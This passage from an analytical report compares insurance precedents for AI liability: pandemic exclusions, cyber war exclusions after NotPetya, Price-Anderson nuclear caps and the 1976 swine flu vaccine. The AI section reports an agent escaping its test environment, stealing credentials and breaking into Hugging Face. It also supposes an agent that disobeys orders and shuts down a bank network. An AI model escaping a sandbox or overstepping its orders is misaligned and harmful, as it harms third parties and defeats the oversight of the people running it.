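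Hartwig also argues that pandemic losses are not random in the way insurers usually require, because governments deliberately ordered the closures. This is less convincing, since insurers worry about deliberate losses mainly when the policyholder can cause them, and businesses had no power to order lockdowns. Insurers can also cover some pandemic losses. Life insurers include pandemics in their models and came through Covid-19 fairly well, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Insurers can use past epidemics to estimate how much a pandemic will raise death claims, but they had no comparable record of governments closing most of the economy.

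Governments covered much of the loss that insurers did not. By August 2020, the US Paycheck Protection Program had lent businesses about $525 billion, more than a thousand times what insurers had paid by November. It eventually lent about $800 billion and forgave most of it. Britain spent about £70 billion on wages for furloughed workers, roughly 40 times the insurance payments in the FCA's data.

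This public support worked like insurance that nobody had paid for in advance, and much of it went to firms that didn't need it. David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that only about a quarter to a third of the Paycheck Protection money supported jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. Baker argues that insurers would have targeted the money much better because they assess each firm's loss. But they might also have paid much more slowly. Three years after Britain's first lockdown, about 5,000 policyholders had still received nothing on claims their insurers had accepted.

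### Why Congress did not create a backstop

Legislators in eleven states and Puerto Rico proposed making insurers pay for Covid-19 losses despite the wording of their policies. None of these bills had passed by June 2021. The Constitution generally bars states from rewriting existing private contracts, and the NAIC warned that the bills could bankrupt insurers.

In May 2020, Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which would have covered only future pandemics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance and Unexpected Risks*, she modeled it on the 2002 terrorism Act but made participation voluntary for insurers and included no surcharge to recover the government's spending. Once total losses passed $250 million and an insurer had met its deductible, the government would pay 95% of the rest, up to a yearly cap of $750 billion.

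In a year that reached the cap, insurers would pay at least $37.75 billion, more than half their 2019 profits, and the government would pay about $700 billion. Even that cap might have been too low, because if APCIA's estimates were right and losses continued at the same rate, insured small businesses alone would reach it in four to ten months.

Insurers wanted a federal backstop after September 11, but their main trade groups opposed the pandemic bill, arguing that insurance was the wrong tool because a pandemic strikes customers everywhere at once. Insurers also had too few claims adjusters to examine millions of claims. The trade groups proposed that the government sell pandemic cover, which would have left insurers with no losses unless they chose to reinsure it. Executives at the insurers Chubb and Farmers and at the broker Marsh disagreed, saying that insurers could manage part of the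 risk, and Chubb published its own plan for sharing the risk with the government.

The bill expired without a vote. A new version in November 2021 would have required insurers to offer pandemic cover, according to Kramer Levin's *Reintroduced PRIA Legislation Would Provide Federal Backstop for Future Pandemics*, but it failed too. The industry's opposition must have hurt the bill's chances, and the emergency loans had made the need look less urgent. The United States still has no pandemic backstop, and the NAIC's guide, updated in June 2026, lists pandemics among the losses that business interruption insurance does not cover.

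### Whether firms prepared

Businesses could buy some cover before 2020. In Washington State, 15 of the 84 insurers and groups a regulator surveyed offered limited virus cover as an add-on to their policies (Insurance Journal, *Washington Commissioner Says Most Business Insurance Policies Exclude Pandemic, Virus Coverage*, 2020). In 2018, Marsh, Munich Re and the data company Metabiota launched PathogenRX, a policy covering income lost in an epidemic, but it had no buyers when Covid-19 arrived.

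The best-known exception is the Wimbledon tennis tournament, whose cancellation insurance covered pandemics. It reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years and collected about $141 million when it cancelled the 2020 event. At that price, premiums would equal payouts if a pandemic cancelled the tournament about once in 70 years. Wimbledon had an unusually good reason to buy, since it earns most of its income in one fortnight. A restaurant may have been sensible to turn down similar cover, because insurers have to charge far more than the expected loss for a risk that hits everyone at once.

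Firms did not save enough to make up for the missing cover. The JPMorgan Chase Institute found in 2016 that the median American small business had enough cash to last 27 days without income, and the median restaurant had enough for 16. The exclusion may have led some firms to save more, though nobody seems to have tested this by comparing firms with and without it. But any effect was far too small to carry the typical restaurant through a closure of several months. Owners who did not know about the exclusion could hardly have saved more because of it.

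Expecting government help can also discourage owners from preparing, an effect that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls charity hazard. It probably had little effect in 2019, when few owners were thinking about pandemics. It could matter more in the next pandemic, because owners have now seen the government pay.

The lack of cover had a clearer effect where someone required it. In 2020, insurers stopped covering British film and television producers against Covid-19, and many producers could not raise money without it. Many productions resumed filming only after the government promised up to £500 million to compensate producers for interruptions.

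None of these firms had caused the pandemic or could have prevented it, so refusing them insurance could at most make them save more or plan better. In this respect they resemble the businesses that use AI models more than the developers that build them. A retailer whose policy excludes AI losses can keep a second supplier or train its staff to work without the model, but it cannot fix the model. The experience of 2020 suggests that many such businesses would not prepare, especially if they had not read the exclusion. It is very weak evidence of how developers would respond, because they can make accidents less likely.

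## Cyberattacks by states: the fight over war exclusions

Virus exclusions mostly held up in American courts because they named the cause of the loss. After a huge cyberattack in 2017, insurers refused claims by citing a much older exclusion for war, which did not mention computers. They lost in court and rewrote the exclusion. The new wording could determine who pays for the worst attacks by governments, including attacks that use AI.

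### What a war exclusion is for

Insurers at Lloyd's began excluding war from ship insurance in the 18th century, and property policies now routinely exclude it. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023), the main ruling on whether the old wording applies to cyberattacks, repeats the usual reasons for excluding war. Insurers base their premiums on accidents and deaths in civilian life, which are a poor guide to the risk of war, and a war could cost more than they can pay. War losses are also correlated, since an invasion can destroy thousands of insured buildings in a month.

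To decide whether a wartime loss was a war loss, courts in earlier cases asked how closely the damage was connected to military operations. A milk plant near Saigon had no cover after a drifting military flare burned it down. But when two ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation, a court decided the collision was not a war loss.

### NotPetya and Merck's claim

In June 2017, hackers hid malware in an update to M.E. Doc, an accounting program used by companies in Ukraine. The malware, later named NotPetya, scrambled a computer's files and displayed a ransom demand. It spread through company networks to at least 64 countries, including Russia. At the American drug company Merck, it infected about 10,000 computers in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018. A White House assessment put the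 worldwide cost at about $10 billion.

Property Claim Services, an insurance data firm, estimated that insurers' share was about $3 billion. Most of it came from silent cover.

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which pay for damage from any cause they do not exclude. Together they covered up to $1.75 billion after Merck bore the first $150 million. They counted corrupted data and software as physical damage, so Merck could meet the physical damage requirement that defeated most American restaurants' claims during Covid-19. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023).

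The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, was highly confident that people working for Russia had very likely organized the attack. Merck sued in August 2018. Many insurers settled over the next few years, leaving eight disputing about $699 million, just under 40% of Merck's total cover.

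In December 2021, the trial judge ruled for Merck. He noted that insurers knew governments sometimes carried out cyberattacks, yet had kept the exclusion's wording virtually the same for many years. Merck therefore "had every right" to expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

On appeal, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covered any government action that reflected ill will. The appeals court rejected this argument in May 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly, and the insurer has to prove that one applies. The judges held that this exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on a civilian software company and its customers, even if a government was behind it. They therefore did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible.

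*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by Kennedys, a law firm that represents insurers, argues that the trial ruling was wrong because it added an undefined idea of "traditional" war to the policy and ignored the meaning of "hostile". The appeals court also weakened its reasoning by describing the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict", although Russian-backed forces had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. The best argument for Merck was the trial judge's point that insurers could have excluded cyberattacks in plain words but had not.

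The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case. They did not publish the terms.

The snack company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich over losses of about $100 million from NotPetya. Its property policy covered damage from malicious computer code, but Zurich refused to pay, citing the same "hostile or warlike" exclusion. They settled in October 2022, during the trial, so the court never ruled on the exclusion. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* lists the two settlements at $1.4 billion and $100 million, but those are the amounts the companies claimed, and they may have accepted less.

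The Merck ruling is well known but narrow. It binds trial courts in New Jersey, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. The judges declined to say which cyberattacks the old exclusion might cover. An English court "might well reach a different conclusion", according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The scope of the old exclusion still matters because many cyber policies sold outside Lloyd's have war exclusions close to a wording from before the Second World War.

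### How insurers rewrote the exclusion

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, published four model exclusions for cyber policies in November 2021, days before Merck won at trial. Bradley complained in *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd’s Market Association* (2022) that they left important terms undefined, including "major detrimental impact". In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers that every standalone cyber policy starting or renewing from the end of March 2023 had to exclude at least some state-backed attacks. The association revised its clauses in January 2023.

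The most widely adopted clause at Lloyd's is the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023). It excludes losses from a war, from a state's cyber operation carried out as part of a war, and from a state's cyber operation that makes another country an "impacted state". A country is impacted if the operation has a "major detrimental impact" on its security, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) uses almost the same definition.

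An insurer that relies on the "impacted state" part of the clause has to show both that a state was behind the attack and that the harm was severe enough. The 2023 revision changed how an insurer can prove the state's involvement. In the 2021 version, Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), government attribution was the "primary but not exclusive" factor. Under the 2023 version, both sides can use any "objectively reasonable evidence", such as a government statement. The 2021 clauses also applied to operations "by or on behalf of a state", as in Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2021), while the newer wording requires that the state carried out, directed or controlled the operation.

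The harm test is even less certain. Simmons & Simmons ask how long an impairment has to last and whether the exclusion still applies if the country recovers quickly, and no court has answered either question.

Lloyd's sorts insurers' clauses into types, which *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) set out for the market. The table shows how the first four types treat different attacks by states.

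| State-backed attack | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a war, insured computers in a warring country | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Part of a war, insured computers elsewhere | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| Outside war, cripples a country, insured computers there | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Outside war, cripples a country, insured computers elsewhere | Excluded | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
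| Outside war, cripples no country | Excluded | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Exclusion No. 4 matches Type 3. The strictest model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), matches Type 1 and excludes every cyber operation by a state, however small. Since January 2025, Lloyd's has not allowed Type 4 clauses. Insurers there can still cover wartime cyberattacks, but only through a clear, separate grant of cover.

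Merck might not win under the new wording. NotPetya disrupted banks, government offices and other services in Ukraine, which may have made Ukraine an impacted state. Exclusion No. 4 preserves cover for computers outside an impacted state, which would seem to include Merck's American computers, unless the operation was carried out "as part of a war". An insurer could argue that NotPetya was part of the conflict in eastern Ukraine. If that argument succeeded, it would not matter where the computers were or how badly Ukraine was hurt. A Type 4 clause would have covered the American computers either way.

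### The attacks of 2026

The war between the United States and Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has led to several cyberattacks that show where the new wording is unclear. On March 11, a group calling itself Handala claimed to have wiped the computers of Stryker, an American medical technology firm (Araullo, 2026, *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries*). The attackers asked for no ransom. Stryker's chief executive later said the company "couldn't make product for almost three weeks", according to MarketBeat.

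Araullo wrote on March 23 that the American government had made no formal finding about who was responsible. But four days earlier, the Justice Department had said that Iran's intelligence ministry used Handala's website to claim credit for the attack. The department did not quite say that the ministry carried out the attack, but an insurer could present the statement as objectively reasonable evidence that it did.

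The attack on Stryker probably did not harm the United States badly enough to trigger the exclusion that most commentary has focused on, since one manufacturer's three-week stoppage is far from crippling American health care. A company in Stryker's position is more at risk from the separate exclusion for operations that are part of a war, which applies regardless of how much harm the attack did. An insurer could point to the date of the attack, Handala's description of it as retaliation, and Stryker's $450 million contract with the Pentagon. The company could reply that wrecking a medical supplier's computers served no military purpose. It is not clear what cyber insurance Stryker had or whether it has made a claim.

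Attacks on water systems in at least seven American states that summer came closer to disrupting an essential service. Snape (2026) reported in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance’s war exclusion debate* that they affected more than 30 community systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. Investigators suspected Iranian hackers but had not confirmed this. Several utilities switched to manual controls, and officials said the water remained safe. Exclusion No. 4 defines a state as a sovereign state, so an insurer would have to show major harm to the functioning of the United States. Serious disruption in Minnesota alone would probably not be enough.

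Spying is easier to classify. In August 2026, American prosecutors announced new charges against members of an Iranian hacking group that had broken into 144 American universities and at least 42 companies. Rosanes (2026) writes in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that attacks on individual companies generally do not meet the harm test, so policies with Exclusion No. 4 should usually pay. Under Exclusion No. 1, the same companies would not be covered if the insurer could prove that Iran directed the hackers.

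Large companies can have both kinds of clause at once, because they buy cover in layers from different insurers. Araullo reports that the broker Marsh has seen clients with five or more war exclusions in one programme. If a company has five layers of $20 million each and only the second insurer uses Exclusion No. 1, the company would have to bear $20 million of a $100 million spying loss itself. The insurers above the second layer might also delay payment while they argued about whether that layer had been used up.

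### Whether companies changed their behavior

Companies that lost cover for state attacks had more reason to protect their computers, but there is little evidence that losing it led them to do more. Nobody seems to have compared firms with and without the new exclusions. Such a comparison would be difficult because ransomware attacks were pushing companies and insurers to improve security in the same years.

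The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the US Treasury, argues that cyber insurance in general has not led to big improvements in security, and that some companies facing higher prices and narrower cover chose to insure themselves or go without. The think tank wants a federal reinsurance programme, so it has reason to stress the market's failures. Its figures do not suggest that many companies dropped their insurance. American cyber premiums fell 7% in 2024, but the number of policies fell only 0.03%, so lower prices or smaller policies explain most of the drop.

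Buyers and brokers have tried to get the cover back. Araullo mentions brokers seeking amendments that restore some cover for collateral damage. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that some insurers at Lloyd's also disliked the 2022 rule because competitors elsewhere did not have to follow it. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported that by August 2026 insurers were again selling cover for state-backed attacks. A company that expects to negotiate its cover back has less reason to spend heavily on managing without it.

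In shipping, by contrast, insurers withdrew war-risk liability cover for the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, and CSIS describes this as a major reason shipowners stayed away. Missiles and mines also deterred them. Ships need liability insurance to dock at most large oil terminals and can avoid a particular strait, whereas a drug company cannot stop using computers when its insurer excludes Russian malware.

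### Who bears the excluded losses

Companies and their shareholders bear most of the losses directly. FedEx said in 2017 that it had no insurance for its losses from NotPetya, which came to about $400 million. Customers can bear some too. Stryker paused shipments while its factories were down, and some customers disconnected from its systems as a precaution and had to use slower, more expensive manual methods.

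No American programme automatically pays for cyber losses that war exclusions leave uncovered. FDD's proposed reinsurance would also omit them, because insurers regard them as impossible to model. FDD suggests that the government could instead sell cyber war insurance or help victims after an attack, as it might after physical war damage.

The new exclusions may have affected payouts less than this suggests. FDD says insurers have paid claims for attacks attributed to governments, and there is no well-known case of an insurer using the new wording to refuse one. Most cyber losses were uninsured anyway. FDD compares about $3 billion in American claims in 2023 with a government estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the country between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the estimate includes harm that cyber policies rarely cover,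 but the gap is very large.

### How the wording would apply to AI

No court has applied a war exclusion to an attack that used AI, so the following is analysis. It uses the 2023 version of Exclusion No. 4 and, unless stated otherwise, assumes the rest of the policy would cover the loss.

Suppose hackers working for a government use a commercial AI model to steal a manufacturer's designs. This has probably happened already. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to target about 30 organizations. The clause applies if a state uses a computer system itself, or if it directs or controls somebody else's use of one, and copying information counts. The state does not have to own the computer, so it should not matter that the model ran on the developer's servers. The insurer and the manufacturer would argue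 over whether the hackers were under the state's "direction" or "control", and the developer's records of what the hackers asked for might be the best evidence. Even if the insurer proved that they were, theft from one manufacturer would not be a "major detrimental impact" on a country, so the manufacturer would keep its cover unless the theft was part of a war.

The result could change if the same hackers shut down a national power grid. Businesses in that country could then lose their cover, and some might sue the AI developer for failing to stop the misuse. The clause excludes "liability" as well as damage, so a developer whose own policy contained it could lose cover for those lawsuits when the claims were largest.

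An AI agent can also carry out a cyberattack without being instructed to. In 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company had told to test its own hacking abilities found a way out of its test environment, stole login credentials and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* says it is far from clear whether existing cyber policies cover such a loss. The war exclusion should not apply, because no state used, directed or controlled the agent. The same would be true if an escaped commercial agent blacked out a whole country, so the new exclusions would not protect insurers from that loss, even though insurers adopted them to limit systemic losses.

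The victim might still struggle to show that the policy covered the loss in the first place. One part of Merck's policies covered computer failures without physical damage, but only after "a malicious act directed at" the company. If an AI agent broke into a company because that was the quickest way to finish a task, the insurer could argue that the break-in was neither malicious nor directed at the company.

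The war exclusion itself would be in dispute if the agent belonged to a government. Suppose an army tells an agent to observe a foreign bank's network, and the agent shuts the network down instead. The insurer would call this the "use of a computer system by" a state. The bank would reply that the clause covers use of a computer "to" disrupt another system, which implies a purpose, and that no official intended the disruption. It could also argue that an agent ignoring its orders is not "under the control of" anyone. The insurer needs to show only one of the clause's three links to a state, and it could reasonably argue that the shutdown was use "by" a state. But a court that resolves unclear wording in the policyholder's favor, as New Jersey's do, could easily side with the bank.

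Criminals who use AI for their own profit should fall outside the exclusion, however much damage they do. Jake Bernardes of the security company Gambit says that AI agents now let one unskilled attacker look like a nation-state (Hinton, 2026, *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State*). Gambit gains if companies believe this, but the claim would matter for insurance even if it were only partly true, because investigators often treat an attack's scale and sophistication as signs that a government was involved. Those signs become less useful when criminals can buy the same abilities, and the insurer still has to prove the attack's link to a government. Some governments also tolerate criminal groups, which is not the same as "direction" or "control".

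Cheaper attacks could therefore leave insurers with more of the correlated losses they were trying to avoid. FDD warns that a single software flaw discovered with AI could affect thousands of organizations at once. If criminals exploited it, insurers could not use the war exclusion to deny any of the claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re already says that "extreme cyber accumulation" is more than private companies can bear, according to Hinton's *Swiss Re* (2026). Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on the largest losses, but its concern fits how cyber losses spread. Insurers that share this concern have good reason to stop basing exclusions on who attacked, and instead lower their coverage limits or exclude attacks that affect too many customers.

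## Nuclear power and vaccines: producers who could not get enough cover

Companies that built reactors or made vaccines could cause the harm themselves, unlike most of the firms that lost cover for terrorism, pandemics and state cyberattacks. This makes them closer precedents for AI. When these companies could not buy enough liability insurance, several threatened to stop production and a few did. Congress then capped their liability or took it over.

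### What insurers offered for reactors

Until 1954 the federal government owned every reactor in the United States and bore the cost of any accident. Congress then allowed private ownership, which left companies liable for harm to the public. Francis McCune of General Electric, which hoped to sell reactors, warned that year that damage could "exceed the corporate assets of any given contractor or insurance company" (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984).

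In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, let ten insurance executives study its data. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but potentially worse than anything industry had known. They worried more about claims from people outside the plant than about damage to the reactor. By May 1956 insurers had formed three pools, which together hoped to offer $60 million to $65 million of cover per plant. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

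Insurers offered reactor owners four times as much cover as they had ever offered before, but it was far too little for a worst-case accident. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The insurance pools would have paid less than 1% of the property damage.

Companies disagreed about how much the shortage of insurance mattered. General Electric wanted a law quickly. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, said it would go ahead with its reactor because the risk would not arise for three or four years, by which time insurers would know more. But its president thought smaller companies might be deterred. Westinghouse and Detroit Edison were willing to wait for further study. In January 1956 a panel advising Congress called federal insurance a threat to private atomic enterprise and recommended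 it only as a last resort.

The industry took a harder line as it developed the first reactors. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, company spokesmen told Congress that their companies would have to leave the nuclear business unless Congress limited their liability. A Westinghouse vice president said the company could not risk its financial stability for a relatively small project.

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, utilities largely refused to enter the market without affordable insurance, but the record is more mixed. Consolidated Edison and Chicago's Commonwealth Edison both received construction permits in May 1956, more than a year before Congress acted. The shortage of cover didn't stop them from starting to build, though it might have stopped them from running the reactors. The companies also had an obvious reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Representative Chet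 Holifield complained in 1955 that businesses that had campaigned for private atomic power were "suddenly becoming a little coy".

### How the Price-Anderson Act answered them

Minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission show that its staff drafted a bill on the assumption that companies would not build and operate reactors without protection beyond private insurance. That draft offered unlimited indemnity, so the government would have paid any accident costs above the private cover.

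In September 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required owners of large reactors to buy the $60 million of insurance that insurers offered and promised another $500 million from the government. Nobody owed victims anything above $560 million. In the worst reactor accident that Brookhaven National Laboratory considered, that sum would have paid for 8% of the property damage and left nothing for deaths and injuries.

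The government charged only $30 a year per megawatt of heat a reactor could produce, so the operator of a 600-megawatt reactor paid $18,000 a year for $500 million of protection.

Congress later made reactor owners take over the government's share. From 1975, each owner had to promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident anywhere in the country. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, these promises totalled $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance reached the $560 million limit. The federal promise for large reactors effectively ended, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

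The liability cap remained, and it now rises as the industry's own funds grow. Congress originally passed the Act for ten years but has extended it repeatedly. The latest extension, passed in 2024, runs to the end of 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

### Who would pay for a reactor accident today

The table uses July 2025 figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

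| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, about $7.9 million per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress votes for more relief | No set amount |

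The cap is a little over $16 billion and changes with inflation and the number of reactors. *Price-Anderson Act*, an earlier Congressional Research Service briefing, put it at about $16.1 billion.

If an accident caused $10 billion in damage to the public, the insurance pool would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would share the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The owner of the failed reactor would pay the same amount for it as other owners would pay for each of theirs. This weakens each owner's liability incentive, but it gives all owners a reason to care how the others run their plants. Victims might also have to wait, because an owner need not pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year.

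The system's one serious test came in 1979, when the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living costs. The pools eventually paid about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Cleaning up the plant cost about $973 million. The NRC afterwards required every site to carry property insurance for this kind of cleanup, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. Owners buy this insurance from their own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

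All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. This exclusion is as broad as any AI exclusion, but a homeowner near a reactor can claim from the Price-Anderson funds instead. An AI exclusion removes cover without creating another fund to pay claims.

### How large the subsidy is

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of a major accident. Estimates of its value vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. Environment America, a group that opposes nuclear power, calls the value "difficult to estimate" in *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy*, but says plants would probably be uneconomic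 to build if their owners had to insure fully.

A rough calculation shows how the answers can differ so much. The Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. If an American accident cost that much, about $184 billion of the damage would be above the cap. The table multiplies that $184 billion by different probabilities of an accident. The government and insurers supposedly used the table's two rates of core damage in the 1970s and early 1980s.

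| Chance of core damage per reactor per year | Every such accident costs $200 billion | One in ten costs $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $9.2 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 in 400 | $460 million | $46 million |

A 1,000-megawatt reactor sells roughly $315 million of electricity a year at $40 per megawatt-hour. The lowest figure in the table would hardly affect its owner, while the highest would exceed that revenue. The highest is not believable, since Three Mile Island's core melted without causing anything like $200 billion in damage. But the range shows why honest analysts can disagree about whether the subsidy matters.

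They may also be measuring different things. These figures are expected losses, which leave out the cost of an insurer's capital. But without the cap, an owner would go bankrupt long before paying $184 billion, so some of what critics count as a subsidy from the Act is protection that bankruptcy would give the owner anyway.

### Whether insurers priced nuclear risk well

Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that nuclear insurers priced their risk with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC and also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* His main evidence is a 1981 study, which inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). The government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* had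 estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Insurers may have been better forecasters than the government, but the premium study can't show that they knew the risk before Three Mile Island, because it was published in 1981, two years after the accident. By 1979 American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years and had two partial meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island and one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966. Anyone could have used those figures to calculate a rate of one partial meltdown per 250 reactor-years.

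A premium is also a poor measure of what an insurer believes. The average site with one reactor now pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. If the whole premium went towards accidents that used up the full limit, it would pay for one about every 455 years. That is close to the 1981 figure, yet Trout says serious safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. The two figures are probably close because the premium also covers expenses, smaller claims and the cost of capital. The pool refunds part of its premiums when claims stay low. The same costs would have made the risk in 1981 look higher than insurers thought it was.

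American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate of one in 400, at least ten would have been expected. The actual rate since 1957 is about one in 2,500, so the insurers' figure was about six times too high and the government's about eight times too low. Reactors have become safer, so no single rate fits every decade. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage at 5% over ten years. If that refers to all 94 reactors then operating, the rate is about one in 19,000 reactor-years, almost the same as the government's 1975 estimate.

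Nuclear insurance has been profitable, but the limit on cover protects insurers from the accidents that are hardest to price. American Nuclear Insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses between 1957 and 2018, roughly the same as today's limit for a single site. Trout interprets insurers' decision to keep more of the risk themselves, instead of passing it to reinsurers, as a sign of growing confidence. The limit suggests less confidence, since the $60 million limit of 1957 would be nearly $700 million in today's money. Insurers now offer less cover per site than they did before they had any experience.

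### Whether insurers made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers inspects the plants it covers and can add a surcharge for poor engineering. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with NRC reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Reactor operators set up INPO after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. The correlation suggests that the insurers' inspectors notice real problems, but mostly the same ones that the NRC and INPO notice.

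The surcharge gives an owner little reason to act. A 20% increase in a $1.1 million premium would cost $220,000, which a 1,000-megawatt reactor takes in from electricity sales in less than six hours. The NRC can shut the whole plant, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting it to change enough.

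Insurers could have far more influence by refusing to renew a policy, because a reactor owner needs proof of cover to keep its licence. But that influence would come from the licensing law. Without that law, a rich owner could run the reactor uninsured.

Trout credits insurers with a large part of the fall in safety incidents. They may have helped, but the NRC tightened its rules and INPO began its inspections in the same years. Owners had also seen an accident destroy an expensive reactor. Separating these effects would require comparing plants with the same regulator and peer inspections but different insurers. American reactors don't allow that comparison because they all buy liability cover from the same pool.

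The insurance executives who studied reactor risk in 1955 thought it "absolutely necessary" for the government's reactor safety committee or a similar body to continue, and they wanted strict safety standards as a condition of licensing. The 1957 Act made the committee a permanent statutory body. Insurers may have done more for safety by insisting on a regulator than by adjusting premiums.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccine

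In early 1976 a new flu virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The government would buy about 200 million doses from four companies at close to cost. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes how liability nearly stopped the programme.

Vaccine makers were already nervous about lawsuits. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against Wyeth for a baby who caught polio after being vaccinated, although Wyeth had put a warning in every carton and experts had testified that the vaccine did not cause the baby's polio. According to *Vaccines and Product Liability*, in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, the ruling meant that a manufacturer would have to pay for anything a jury blamed on its vaccine, whatever warning it gave.

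In April Merck's insurer told the company that it would exclude swine flu claims from July 1. By the end of June, none of the four manufacturers could get cover. According to the book's chapter *Liability*, insurers seemed more worried about the cost of handling claims than about large awards. Their policies required them to defend the manufacturers even against baseless lawsuits, and they had no experience to help them estimate how many lawsuits would follow from 200 million doses. The industry also said it had lost more than $7 billion worldwide on product liability in the previous two years. One insurance company's president thought the government should take the risk, since "it certainly could, we couldn't".

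The manufacturers refused to insure themselves, even temporarily. They kept making vaccine but would not bottle it, so about 100 million doses sat in vats. Merrell, which was supposed to supply a quarter of the total, said in July that it would stop buying the eggs in which it grew the virus. Merrell later said it had stopped only because it had met its first quota, and Parke-Davis had lost weeks by using the wrong virus. Still, each week that the vaccine stayed unbottled delayed the first injections by at least a week.

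Under pressure from Congress, insurers tried to form a pool in late July. They found enough members for the first layer of cover, but no insurer would cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. The chapter *Legislation* describes how a coincidence then saved the programme, when a mysterious illness began killing people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out on August 5, but support for the bill had already grown, and Ford signed it a week later.

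Under the new law, anyone injured by the vaccine had to claim against the federal government, which could then sue a negligent manufacturer. Insurers that had refused to cover the vaccine at any price quickly agreed to provide $220 million of cover once the government had agreed to process the claims and fight the baseless ones. The cover applied above the first $10 million, which the manufacturers would bear themselves, and the insurers collected $8.5 million in premiums.

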